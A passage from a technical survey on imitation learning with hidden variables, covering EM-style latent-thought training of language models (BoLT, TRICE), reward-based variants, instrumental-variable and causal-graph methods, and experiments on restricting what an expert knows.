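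Two methods from 2023 made the link to hidden-variable models explicit. Avi Singh and colleagues presented ReST-EM's cycle of sampling, filtering and retraining as EM. Du Phan, Matthew Hoffman and colleagues designed TRICE to maximise the probability of the right answer averaged over all possible reasoning. TRICE stored one successful piece of reasoning per question, so a question stayed in training even when new attempts at it failed.

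A filter that keeps a thought only if the model then reproduces the text exactly is useless for ordinary web pages. A model will almost never reproduce a whole paragraph word for word, so the filter would reject nearly every thought.

### One round of BoLT

Ruan and colleagues replace the filter with weights in a method called BoLT, short for Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts. Their learner is TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It first trains on 240 million tokens of text for which a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, has written the thoughts. Each round then has four steps:

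1. A program cuts every document into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk X, the current model reads the chunk and the three before it, and writes K candidate thoughts. These are draws from its approximate posterior q(Z | X).
2. The program gives each candidate the weight *w* = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).
3. It picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to the weights.
4. A model trains on the text with the chosen thoughts inserted, and writes the candidates for the next round.

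A single network learns both p and q. During training, a coin flip determines whether a thought goes before its chunk, which trains p(Z, X), or after it, which trains q(Z | X).

Suppose a page states that two consecutive squares differ by 35, and the next chunk is "so the larger one is 324". The model writes four candidates. (The probabilities here are invented, and those of real paragraphs are far smaller.)

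| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*n* + 1 = 35, so *n* = 17, and 18² = 324 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 67% |
| The gaps between squares keep growing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 11% |
| The larger square is 324 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Half of 35 is about 17, and 17² = 289 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 11% |

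The weight of the first thought is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.03 = 0.6. The third thought predicts the text perfectly, but it gets a low weight because it is improbable without the answer. Dividing by q also corrects for how often the model proposes each thought. A thought proposed twice as often as it would occur under the posterior gets half the weight.

### Why the number of candidates matters

Suppose a fifth of the thoughts the model proposes are sound derivations with a weight of 0.6, and the rest have a weight of 0.1. The average weight is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. This equals p(X), because averaging p(Z, X)/q(Z | X) over draws from q gives the sum of p(Z, X) over all thoughts. Sound derivations contribute 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the average, so their exact posterior probability is 0.12/0.2 = 60%, three times their share of the proposals.

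With K candidates, the evidence lower bound becomes the expected value of log[(*w*₁ + … + *w*_K)/K]:

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen thought is a derivation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −1.94 |
| 2 | 31% | −1.83 |
| 4 | 43% | −1.74 |
| 8 | 51% | −1.67 |
| Unlimited | 60% | −1.61 |

An average of many weights stays closer to p(X) than a single weight does, so its logarithm is on average closer to log p(X). *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) makes a related argument for training on a sum over several thoughts. Poor thoughts add only small terms to the sum, and the probability that at least one thought is good approaches 1 as the number of thoughts grows. In the example, that probability is 59% with four thoughts.

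With a single candidate, no selection is possible, so the model trains on its own thoughts unweighted. This training does not change q on average, because the data contain each kind of thought as often as q already generates it. The other half of the model, p, can still learn to use these thoughts, but only a fifth of them remain derivations. Ruan and colleagues say they chose the weighting because it is unclear whether training on unselected thoughts would improve a model.

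Weighting would also stop helping if a model fitted its training thoughts perfectly. In that case p(Z, X) would equal q(Z | X) times the frequency of the text, so all candidates for a given text would have the same weight. BoLT can improve because real models fit imperfectly and give a higher p(Z) to thoughts that follow a pattern they can learn. EM's guarantee doesn't cover BoLT, because BoLT samples one thought per chunk from a few candidates and uses ordinary gradient training for the M-step.

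### Thoughts from a stronger model

Ruan and colleagues report two main results, only one of which involves EM. In the experiment without EM, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, and TinyLlama trained on them. The comparison methods had the same budget of 8 billion training tokens. MATH is a test of competition problems, and GSM8K is a test of school word problems.

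| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning written in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with separate thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Much of the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. Its paraphrases with reasoning account for about 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH. The other six points support treating the thoughts as a hidden variable that explains a particular piece of text. When the researchers mixed the same thoughts into the training text without pairing each with the chunk it explained, the model scored 22.4% on MATH.

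### Thoughts from the model itself

The other experiment tested the full loop on 1.92 billion tokens, with four candidates per chunk. Every round retrained the original TinyLlama on the same pages, so only the quality of the thoughts could improve. MATH scores, measured with a few worked examples in the prompt, rose for three rounds and then levelled off. The lower bound on held-out text was still improving in the fourth round, as were MATH scores after fine-tuning on MATH's training problems. The models also beat TinyLlama trained on the raw pages for the same total number of tokens. Each curve shows the best score its run had reached so far, which inflates the figures, but the unselected scores give a similar ranking with more noise.

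The researchers also varied K, the number of candidates, in the first round. Both the lower bound and the MATH score rose each time K doubled, from one to eight. More candidates also require more computation. With about 2.4 tokens of thought per token of text, four candidates require generating some 18 billion tokens per round, compared with about 13 billion tokens for training the next model.

A further test gives the clearest evidence that the alternation itself matters. The model trained on a series of new collections of pages and wrote the thoughts for each collection. In the comparison runs, an earlier version of the model kept writing the thoughts. The runs that always used the latest version scored higher on MATH, and their lead grew in later rounds.

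On GSM8K, however, scores with worked examples fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of models trained on raw pages. Ruan and colleagues suggest that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the model's understanding of everyday language, and its predictions of general web text also got worse. The decline in GSM8K scores disappeared after training on the benchmark's practice problems. The experiments all used one small model and mostly mathematical text, so they don't show how the loop performs with larger models or other subjects.

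### Where a reward replaces the text

BoLT gives a thought a high weight if it makes the recorded text probable, whereas the reinforcement-learning version of EM does so if the thought leads to a high reward. Xu uses this version to train language models on mathematics. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model trains on all the solutions, each weighted by the result of its check.

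Xu's algorithm is simpler than GRPO, a widely used method that takes the ratio of each new solution's probability under the current model to its probability under an older version, and limits how much that ratio can affect an update. Xu omits both the ratio and the limit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu's algorithm scored 88.8% on GSM8K against 86.7% for GRPO, and 74.2% against 73.0% on the harder MATH problems. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly ahead on MATH. The largest gap, 91.8% against 0.4%, came from a run in which GRPO failed to learn. GRPO reached 75.5% on MATH with the same model, so the failure probably reflects unsuitable settings. These results suggest that the ratio is often unnecessary, but they don't test the EM theory, because the theory doesn't cover the algorithm's negative weights.

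The method is still close to imitation with hidden reasoning if the checker only compares answers with the recorded ones. But when the checker runs tests on code, any program that passes earns the reward, no matter how little it resembles an expert's. The method is then no longer imitation, because the demonstrations no longer affect the result.

Reinforcement learning can also perform the inference step in an imitation method. *BRiTE* uses it to train a model to write thoughts that approximately follow the posterior, then fits the model to those thoughts and the answers together. The method provably converges at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

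### Learning without a checker

Most writing has no checker. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model using only questions paired with recorded answers. The model reads a question, writes a thought without seeing the answer, and gets a reward based on how probable the thought makes the recorded answer. Because each thought Z is drawn from p(Z), BoLT's weight would reduce to p(answer | Z).

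Several earlier methods use the same idea but combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens differently. Multiplying them gives the likelihood, as in EM. Averaging them, as a 2025 method called RLPR does, can discourage reasoning. Suppose an answer has nine easy tokens with probability 0.95 and one hard token with probability 0.05, so the average is 0.86. A thought then raises the hard token to 0.80 but lowers each easy one to 0.87. The average hardly changes, but the whole answer becomes about seven times as probable.

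In the experiments, RLPR's thoughts quickly became short and repetitive. Like RLPR, the best new variant adds up token probabilities, but it gives more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without a thought. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the overall score on nine benchmarks to 56.2, from 46.0 for ordinary training on the same answers. RLPR scored 50.8. GSM8K rose from 29% to 76%, while a test of recalling obscure facts barely changed, as one would expect if the gain came from reasoning. A method that used the plain likelihood, which is the objective EM would maximise, scored 48.1, lower than both RLPR and the new variant.

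In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic, much like the discriminator in GAIL, and reward the model when the critic classifies its answer as the expert's. This avoids computing a posterior over thoughts. On difficult mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for training on the recorded answer's probability and 66.2% for training with a checker.

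### Thoughts that justify a known answer

A thought generator that has seen the answer may write a justification that nobody could have found without it, but a model trained on such thoughts must later reason without the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the thoughts depend on the answer in three ways: how many of the answer's words appear in the thought, how much more certain the generator is of each next token when it can see the answer, and how much the finished thought helps predict the answer.

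Telling the generator to hide the answer didn't work. With a strongly worded instruction, the score for shared words fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.5, but the score for the generator's extra certainty rose from 47.5 to 52.7. The researchers suggest that the generator has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Asking first for an abstract plan, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, lowered all three scores.

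After Qwen3-8B was trained on thoughts written with the answer visible, its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Most of this drop may have come from the training questions, which contained little comparable mathematics, rather than from the visible answer. Even the best version with plans scored only 44.2%. On a test of open-ended questions, thoughts written without the answer did slightly better than thoughts written with it, scoring 45.2% against 44.0%.

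BoLT's generator also receives the text it has to explain, as an E-step requires. BoLT's importance weights give some protection against after-the-fact justifications, because they penalise thoughts that become much more probable once the text is given, such as "The larger square is 324" in the example. The weights can't help if every candidate thought is a justification of this kind.

### What the starting model can propose

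The weights apply only to thoughts that the model writes. If one thought in a thousand is useful, a set of four candidates will include a useful one about 0.4% of the time. EM has a similar problem when it starts from a poor initial guess, which is why BoLT begins with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini.

Cai and colleagues found a clear case in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 2.0% of the puzzles. Rewarding thoughts for making the expert's answer more probable raised this only to 2.2%. Asking the model to explain the expert's answers and then training it on its explanations gave 12.5%, below the 40.7% from cloning the answers without thoughts. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too poor to learn from. The effect of training on explanations depends on the model's ability. On the mathematics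 problems, it did worse than cloning with a 3-billion-parameter model (32.3% against 39.0%) but better with a 7-billion-parameter one (48.6% against 42.3%).

Repeated training on a model's own thoughts can also reduce their variety. Once the model stops writing a kind of thought, weighting can't bring it back, just as a context's probability of going left could never rise above zero once it reached zero in the four-demonstration example. BoLT limits this loss by picking candidates in proportion to their weights instead of always taking the best one. Ruan and colleagues still warn that repeated rounds may amplify a model's biases.

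### Do the thoughts resemble the writer's?

Nobody recorded what people were thinking when they wrote BoLT's web pages, so better test scores can't show that the inferred thoughts match the writers' own. The likelihood can't show this either, because very different thoughts can explain the same text equally well. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to provide missing background knowledge and step-by-step derivations, which may help a learner more than the writers' real thoughts, with their guesses and dead ends.

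Direct comparisons suggest that models' reasoning only partly resembles people's. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' continuations with what students had said aloud while working with a tutoring program. The models' versions were too coherent, wordy and confident.

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their thoughts privately while they used a chatbot for tasks they chose. Three leading models of early 2026 then tried to infer these thoughts from the conversations. Another language model rated how similar the inferred thoughts were to the recorded ones on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for people's reasons for sending a message and 2.54 for their reactions to a reply. The inferring models were not trained with BoLT or a similar loop, so the study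 doesn't show whether repeated rounds would bring the inferred thoughts closer to the real ones.

When the models received people's notes of their real thoughts as well as the conversation, the similarity between the predicted and actual next messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point scale. This supports the premise that a writer's hidden thoughts contain information that the text leaves out. Some of the gain may simply come from notes that almost state the next request, such as a note that a reply was too general. Writing the notes may also have changed what people thought, and the notes could include only thoughts they were aware of.

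## Comparison with methods that do not infer the hidden variable

Alternating inference needs a model of how the hidden variable affects the expert or the environment, and that model can be wrong. DAgger avoids needing such a model by querying the expert, and GAIL by running the policy in the environment. Other methods need neither expert queries nor environment interaction, but each has its own requirement, such as a history that contains what the expert knew or an expert that the researchers can redesign.

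### When the history already contains the answer

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm task to work out how little a policy has to remember to reproduce an expert. At the start of the task, the arm sees one cue for which side of an object to grasp and another for which of two slots to put it in. It then has to wait before grasping the object and again before placing it.

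During the first wait, the expert does the same thing whatever the cues were, so the current action requires no memory. But the policy will need both cues later, and there are four equally likely combinations, so it has to carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After the grasp, only the slot matters, so it has to carry 1 bit, and after the placement, 0 bits. If the arm were going to see the slot cue again before placing the object, the policy wouldn't have to carry that cue through the wait.

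The general rule is that two histories can share a memory state if the expert would act the same way after both, now and after any further events that could follow both. When this rule sorts the histories into separate groups, storing the group is enough, and no policy that reproduces the expert exactly can store less. (Sometimes history A can share a state with B, and B with C, but not A with C. Finding the minimum then requires a search.)

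The best argument for memory over inference is that a hidden variable can affect the environment without affecting what the expert does. In another of the tasks, the object had one of up to 512 masses. The mass changed how the arm moved but not which actions the expert chose, so the policy didn't need to remember it. The trained policies stored at most 0.1 bits during the grasp and succeeded in 91% to 99% of trials. When Li and colleagues also made the memory identify the mass, it stored 8.2 bits in the largest test and success fell to 23%. Most of this drop came from making one small memory do both jobs, since success returned to 96% with a separate memory for the mass. Training an inference network to predict the next state, as Vuorio and colleagues do, would also encourage it to encode the mass.

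Even when we know how much memory a policy needs, learning to use it can still be hard. Ordinary training succeeded less often as the delay between a cue and its use grew. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with access to the whole history, to predict the expert's action at a random later step. They also trained the policy's memory to support the same predictions, gradually phased out this extra training, and removed the second network before testing.

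With this help, 36 of 40 training runs on the grasp-and-place task and a variant with more cues learned a memory that contained the required information. In the hardest version, with camera images and the longest delay, the number of runs that learned such a memory rose from 0 of 8 to 6 of 8, in runs that the researchers hadn't used to choose their settings. The success rate rose from 8% to 57%, and imprecise movements caused some of the remaining failures. Networks that kept the full history succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials in the settings tested, so a practitioner with enough computing power to run them may not need a compact memory.

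Training can also fail to learn a distinction that has little effect on the likelihood. In a small test, the expert saw one of three equally likely signals and later chose between left and right. It went left 70% of the time after two of the signals and 30% after the third. The best policy without memory goes left 57% of the time, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about each choice. Remembering whether the third signal appeared lowers this to 0.88, a gain of 0.1 bits. Four of eight runs learned the distinction, and none did once the researchers added a penalty for storing information. The penalty is too small to explain this alone. With a weight of 0.01, carrying the required 0.92 bits through two steps would add about 0.02 bits to the loss, much less than the gain. Training therefore missed a better solution, as it can in posterior collapse.

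A high success rate doesn't prove that a policy remembers anything. When Li and colleagues made the held object appear 8 mm higher or lower, depending on which slot was correct, success rose from 59% to 96%. Many policies could then choose the right slot without remembering it throughout the wait.

The theory assumes that the history always determines how the expert will act. Every hidden value that fits the history then gives the expert's next action the same probability, so the policy factor cancels from the naive posterior and the learner can't latch. Under this condition, cloning with a memory is preferable to alternating inference, which would add ways to fail but no information. The condition excludes drivers who have heard a forecast that the car never received. For them, cloning with a memory results in the naive posterior.

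### Earlier history as an instrument

Recorded actions can also contain noise that the expert didn't intend. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses airline tickets to explain the difficulty. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a program that learns from past records may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs change the price of a ticket but not how many people want to travel, so comparing sales when fuel is cheap and when it is expensive isolates the effect of the price. Economists call a variable like the fuel cost an instrument.

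DML-IL, the method of Shao and colleagues from the earlier section on simulated tasks, applies this idea to imitation. It separates two kinds of hidden variable. The expert sees the first kind, such as seasonal demand, and acts on it. Nobody sees the second kind, such as a fluctuation in operating costs that alters the final price. If *u*ₜ is what the expert sees and *e*ₜ is the noise, the recorded action is

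*a*ₜ = π_E(*s*ₜ, *u*ₜ) + *e*ₜ.

A learner should respond to *u*ₜ as the expert does, but it shouldn't copy the noise *e*ₜ. Cloning copies some of the noise whenever the noise also affects the state.

Suppose an expert flying a drone at position *s* always chooses the action 2*s*. A gust *e* is added to both the position and the recorded action, so *s* = *z* + *e* and the recorded action is 2*s* + *e*. Here *z* is the position predicted from older history, and it is independent of *e* and has the same variance. A straight-line fit of the recorded action to *s* has a slope of 2.5, because half of the variation in *s* comes from the gust. A cloned policy that also receives *z* can recover the gust as *s* − *z*, so it learns 3*s* − *z*. This fits the recordings perfectly but overreacts to changes in position. Instrumental-variable regression uses *z* as the instrument because *z* is unrelated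 to the gust. When *z* rises by 1, the average position rises by 1 and the average action by 2, which gives the correct slope of 2.

DML-IL assumes that noise from more than *k* steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The history up to that point, *h*ₜ₋ₖ, can then serve as the instrument, and the learner looks for a policy that satisfies

E[ *a*ₜ − π(*h*ₜ) | *h*ₜ₋ₖ ] = 0.

The policy's error must average zero for every possible older history. The program first learns to simulate the last *k* steps given the older history, then trains the policy on the simulated histories.

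A wrong policy can also satisfy this equation, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. If the policy can use only *s*, the drone example has one solution, 2*s*. But DML-IL also needs the older history as an input, because that history contains evidence about what the expert saw. Any policy *bs* + *cz* with *b* + *c* = 2 then satisfies the equation, including the cloned policy 3*s* − *z*. In general, cloning with the full history makes the average error zero for every history, and therefore for every older part of it, so the cloned policy satisfies the equation. The equation can identify the right policy only if something else, such as a restriction on the policy network, rules out the cloned one.

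The paper's error bound has the same limitation. It states that the learner's total reward over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most

T²(*c*εν + 2δ).

ε is the error that remains in the equation after training, and ν measures how far a policy can be from the expert's while still nearly satisfying the equation. The constant *c* depends on the noise distribution, and δ measures how much of what the expert saw can't be inferred from the history. If the allowed policies include the cloned one, ν is infinite. Even if ν were finite, δ = 0.01 would contribute 5,000 over the 500 steps of the paper's recordings, which is more than the expert's total reward could be if the reward per step were at most 1.

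The experiments are therefore better evidence for DML-IL than the theorem is. One of the learners it outperformed, ResiduIL, used the same instrument but had no memory in its policy. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but couldn't respond to the season or the changing target speed. DML-IL's lead suggests that its policy learned something about what the expert saw, although the comparison doesn't show how it avoided the cloned solution.

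DML-IL is preferable to alternating inference when brief noise has affected both the states and the recorded actions and the noise distribution is unknown. EM would need a model of the noise, or its M-step would copy the noise along with the expert's choices. DML-IL instead needs an upper limit on how long the noise lasts, and it requires the noise to be additive in the action. Shao and colleagues note that healthcare data often violate the additivity requirement and that the limit usually can't be verified from the data.

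### Two noisy views of the same hidden state

Sometimes the learner has an unreliable measurement of the hidden variable. CausIL, from *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, uses such measurements during training without estimating the hidden variable for any particular recording. The learned policy takes only the current state as input. It chooses the action the expert would take most often in that state if the hidden variable had the same distribution there as it does overall.

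Suppose the braking rates from the icy bend example, 90% on ice and 20% on a dry road, apply at one speed. If a quarter of the mornings at that speed were icy, the same share as overall, drivers would brake on 37.5% of those mornings. The learner can't compute this rate directly because it doesn't observe which mornings were icy. It can't use the observed braking rate at that speed either, because careful drivers reach that speed less often on ice.

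The learner does have a crude ice sensor, and it knows whether the car slipped a moment earlier. The recordings at that speed show the following:

| | Sensor reports ice | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| The car had slipped | 60% | 62% |
| The car had not slipped | 35% | 27% |
| All mornings, at any speed | 42.5% | ? |

Between the first two rows, the sensor's rate rises by 25 points and the braking rate by 35, or 1.4 points of braking per point of sensor reports. Both rates depend on slipping only through the share of icy mornings, so the pairs of rates lie on a straight line. The missing entry is therefore 27 + 1.4 × (42.5 − 35) = 37.5%, which is correct, and the calculation doesn't require the sensor's error rate. For hidden variables with more than two values, CausIL replaces the straight line with a matrix inversion, which requires both measurements to have at least as many distinct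 values as the hidden variable.

The resulting policy doesn't use the sensor, so it still works if a later car has a different one. It also stays roughly the same under other changes, as long as the expert's rule and the overall frequency of ice don't change much. But in this example it would never brake at the bend, even on ice, because the expert usually doesn't brake there. Alternating inference is better for a car that must respond to ice on a particular morning.

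CausIL's main test used real intensive-care records of vital signs, with blood lactate as the hidden variable. The database didn't include the doctors' treatments, so the researchers simulated them with a rule. CausIL predicted these treatments more accurately than cloning when the mix of patients or the measurement error changed between training and testing. The test suggests that CausIL is robust to such changes, but it can't show whether real doctors satisfy the method's assumptions.

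### What a causal graph can guarantee

In 2020, Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim studied when a learner that observes less than the expert can still match the expert's results. They used causal graphs, which have an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Matching the expert is sometimes impossible. In the earlier example with a prize and a frog, the location of the prize affects both the expert's choice and the result, and the learner observes nothing that can substitute for it.

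The guarantee depends on a backdoor criterion, which requires a set of observations that accounts for every connection between the action and the result except the action's own effect. A learner with such a set can clone the expert using those observations alone. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the criterion to sequences of decisions in 2021. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) describe the extended criterion as complete, meaning that it finds every graph for which imitation is guaranteed. For any other graph, the learner can't match the expert in at least one environment, though imitation may still be easy in a particular environment.

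The criterion is stricter than the goal of alternating inference. In the five-armed bandit, a learner can't match the expert on its first pull, but it can identify the right arm from the feedback and catch up. Failing the criterion is therefore no reason to give up on inference if the learner can recover from early mistakes.

A graph can also show which observations to leave out. Tagor and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a maze with wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. The compass helped predict the expert's turns in the demonstrations but became misleading when the wind changed. The graph shows that the compass reading depends on the wind and the robot's direction and affects nothing else, so the criterion excludes it.

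Applying the full criterion to an episode of 1,000 steps would be impractical, because the set of relevant past observations keeps growing. The researchers therefore assumed that direct influences reach back at most *k* steps and that the graph has the same structure at every step. This allowed them to analyse a graph of only *k* + 1 steps and reuse the resulting sets of observations throughout the episode. They proved that the reused sets still satisfy the criterion. In the larger ant maze, values of *k* from 1 to 10 worked best.

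The experiments compared four learning methods, each with and without the misleading sensor. One, SQIL, gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's own, then applies reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal under changed conditions. In the humanoid tasks, ground tremors replaced the wind and a vibration sensor replaced the compass.

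| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn | Best method that used the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Leaving out the sensor made a large difference in the first three tasks. In the last task, the differences were within the margin of error, apart from GAIL's failure. When conditions matched those in the demonstrations, versions with and without the sensor did about equally well. The large differences appeared when conditions changed, so ordinary testing before deployment would not have revealed the problem.

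The guarantee also doesn't cover the ant test because, as Tagor and colleagues acknowledge, the hidden direction breaks the condition for exact imitation. The evidence that imitation succeeds with the remaining observations is therefore experimental. An inference method could instead treat the wind as a context, estimate it from the robot's movement and correct the compass, but the study doesn't include one.

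A causal graph is most useful when engineers know how the sensors work and which conditions may change, and when the learner can act well without the hidden variable. Its usefulness depends on drawing it correctly. Engineers can also combine the graph with alternating inference, using it to exclude misleading inputs before the first E-step.

### Giving the expert less information

Researchers who program the expert can avoid part of the problem by making the expert act only on what a learner could find out. The learner then doesn't have to infer private knowledge from the expert's actions. Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, tried this with a simulated robot that had to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as it could in a limited number of steps.

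The researchers wrote two experts. The first was given the location of every target and only had to plan a route. The second was given the layout of the rooms it had seen and what was visible through their doorways, and it used experience from other homes to estimate which unexplored room was worth entering. The researchers trained a separate copy of the same video-and-language model on each expert's demonstrations, with the same homes, step limits and number of examples. These students received camera images, an instruction and the number of steps remaining.

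An expert that knows the targets may turn left in one home and right in another, even when the views look identical. The student can learn only an average of the two, as in ordinary cloning with a hidden variable. The second expert does not know what is behind either door, so its choices depend on information that the student could in principle obtain.

| Steps allowed | Expert that knows the targets | Its student | Expert that has to search | Its student |
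|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 45.0% | 91.6% | 58.0% |
| 800 | 100% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 65.5% | 98.0% | 72.7% |

The weaker expert's student performed better at every step limit. Each student's figure has a 95% margin of about seven points, so the ranges overlap at every limit. If the two margins are independent, only the 13-point difference at 400 steps is clearly larger than chance would explain. That difference may be less certain than it looks, because the 100 trials at each limit came from only ten homes.

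The experts differed in more than their information. One planned from object to object and the other from room to room, and they moved through the rooms differently. Meher and colleagues suggest two experts that would separate these factors: one that plans by room but knows what every room contains, and one that plans by object but knows only the objects it has seen. The study shows that a better expert can be a worse teacher, but until someone tests these two experts, we won't know whether the better expert's extra knowledge is the reason.

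Both students also had poor memory of where they had been. At the two longest limits, over 90% of the better student's forward moves were over ground it had already covered. A simple program that kept a map and always went to the nearest unexplored area found 93.8% of the targets in 2,000 steps. For long searches, a better memory might therefore help more than a better choice of expert.

Unlike inference, restricting what the expert knows can give the learner examples of how to search. An expert that knows the targets never demonstrates searching, so even a learner that infers its knowledge perfectly has no example to copy. At deployment, that learner could guess where a target is and go there, as in Thompson sampling, but it wouldn't choose a room for what it might learn inside. An expert that has to search can demonstrate such choices, so restricting the expert is the better option when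 the researchers can program one and a large part of the task is finding things out. It can't help with existing recordings of people, because nobody can remove their knowledge afterwards.
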